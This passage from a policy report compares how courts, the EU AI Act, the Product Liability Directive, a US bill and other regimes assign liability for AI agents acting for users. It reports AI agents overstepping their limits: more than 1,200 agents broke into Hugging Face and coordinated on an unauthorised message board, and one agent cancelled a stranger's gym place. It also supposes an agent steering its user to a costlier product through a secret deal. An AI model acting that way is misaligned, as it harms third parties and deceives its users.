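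The model could work for narrower functions. A regulator might authorise a company's agent to make and cancel its own user's reservations, or to spend up to £200 at registered shops. The company would be responsible for failures within that function, and an insurer would pay the injured person first. If the user asked for something outside it, or changed the agent's instructions in a way the company had prohibited, the user would remain responsible. The company would clearly be responsible for the gym cancellation, because removing another customer would be a failure of the authorised function.

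A scheme like this would cost money to run, and it might favour large companies that can afford the tests. It would also need a rule for free software, because nobody takes responsibility for a copy of OpenClaw as a manufacturer does for a car. The obvious rule is to let people run unauthorised agents but give them no immunity, much as someone who fits a homemade autopilot to an old car still counts as its driver.

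### A bill about loyalty and access

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in July 2026. The bill would create a register of companies that supply AI agents to consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reported that it was pending before the Senate's commerce committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

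The bill would give users a "right of delegation", requiring large platforms to let a registered agent shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as its user. The agent would enter through its own interface, so the platform could impose security conditions and cut off an agent that misbehaved. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) says agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. The platform would have to report refusals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator.

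In return, agents would owe their users duties like those of a trustee. They would have to follow users' instructions, meet their expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and maintain "real-time auditable records". An agent that steered its user to a more expensive product because of a secret deal would clearly breach these duties. In practice, the duties would fall on the companies that provide the agents, and the FTC could remove a company from the register or seek civil penalties.

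Goodman (2026), a law professor, welcomes the prospect of agents as a "computational counterweight to platform domination". The bill does more to promote competition than to address what happens when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill does not determine whether the agent can bind the user to that booking, or how the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider would divide the loss if the agent exceeded its authority. The auditable record would show what happened, but the parties would have to dispute the charge under existing law.

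### Links that no law covers

None of these regimes deals properly with work that passes between agents belonging to different owners. The AI Act comes nearest, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers about the information and technical help it needs. But if one company's agent picks another company's agent in the middle of a task, no person has chosen the supplier and there may be no agreement. The Act also does not require the two companies to keep logs that match. AB 316 would stop either company from blaming its software's autonomy, but each could still blame the other. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court might first have to decide whether the second company's agent was a component of the first company's product.

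According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. All of the agents belonged to one company, so an investigator could ask that company for its records. If they had belonged to fifty companies, none of these laws would have required the companies to keep their records in a form that an investigator could combine.

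A second large gap concerns individuals who run open-source agents. The AI Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so the gym user would have had no duties under Article 26 even if his agent had been high-risk. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Singapore's framework addresses organisations. Warner's bill is written for consumers who get their agents from a provider, and does not deal with an agent that operates the user's own browser and appears to the website as the user. AB 316 does cover individuals, since it applies to anyone who "used" AI, but it does not help someone who cannot find the user.

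The person harmed may not know there is anyone to find. The AI Act's rule about telling people they are dealing with AI applies when an agent communicates with them, and Article 26 requires notice only for certain high-risk decisions. These laws would not clearly have required the gym, the booking company or the user to tell the stranger that an AI agent had cancelled the place.

### The answers compared

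| Regime and its status in December 2026 | Whose objective counts? | How does it treat delegation? | What record does it require? | What remedy follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v Air Canada* (decided in 2024, not binding on courts) | Nobody's; the tribunal judged what the customer saw | The chatbot is part of the company's website | None, but missing evidence can count against a party | Damages for carelessness |
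| California's AB 316 (in force) | Not addressed | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI cannot blame its autonomy | None | None of its own; it removes one defence |
| EU AI Act (partly in force; main high-risk duties start in December 2027) | The provider's, through the system's intended purpose | The deployer must follow instructions and appoint capable overseers | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months, and incident reports | Suspension, correction, fines and some explanations, but no damages |
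| EU Product Liability Directive (due in national law by 9 December 2026) | Nobody's; the test is the safety people are entitled to expect | The manufacturer pays for defects without proof of fault | None in advance, but courts can order disclosure | Damages to individuals for injury, property and non-professional data |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework (voluntary) | The organisation's | Limit the agent's access and have people approve serious steps | Monitoring and a traceable identity, as advice | None of its own |
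| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (passed; full scheme planned for 2027) | Nobody's; the test is safe and legal driving | Responsibility for driving moves from the user to an authorised company | Data that regulators require from the company | Orders, fines and suspension; insurers compensate victims under the 2018 Act |
| US AI AGENT Act (a bill) | The user's | Users may delegate account access to registered agents | Real-time auditable records | FTC penalties and removal from the register, but no rule for dividing losses |
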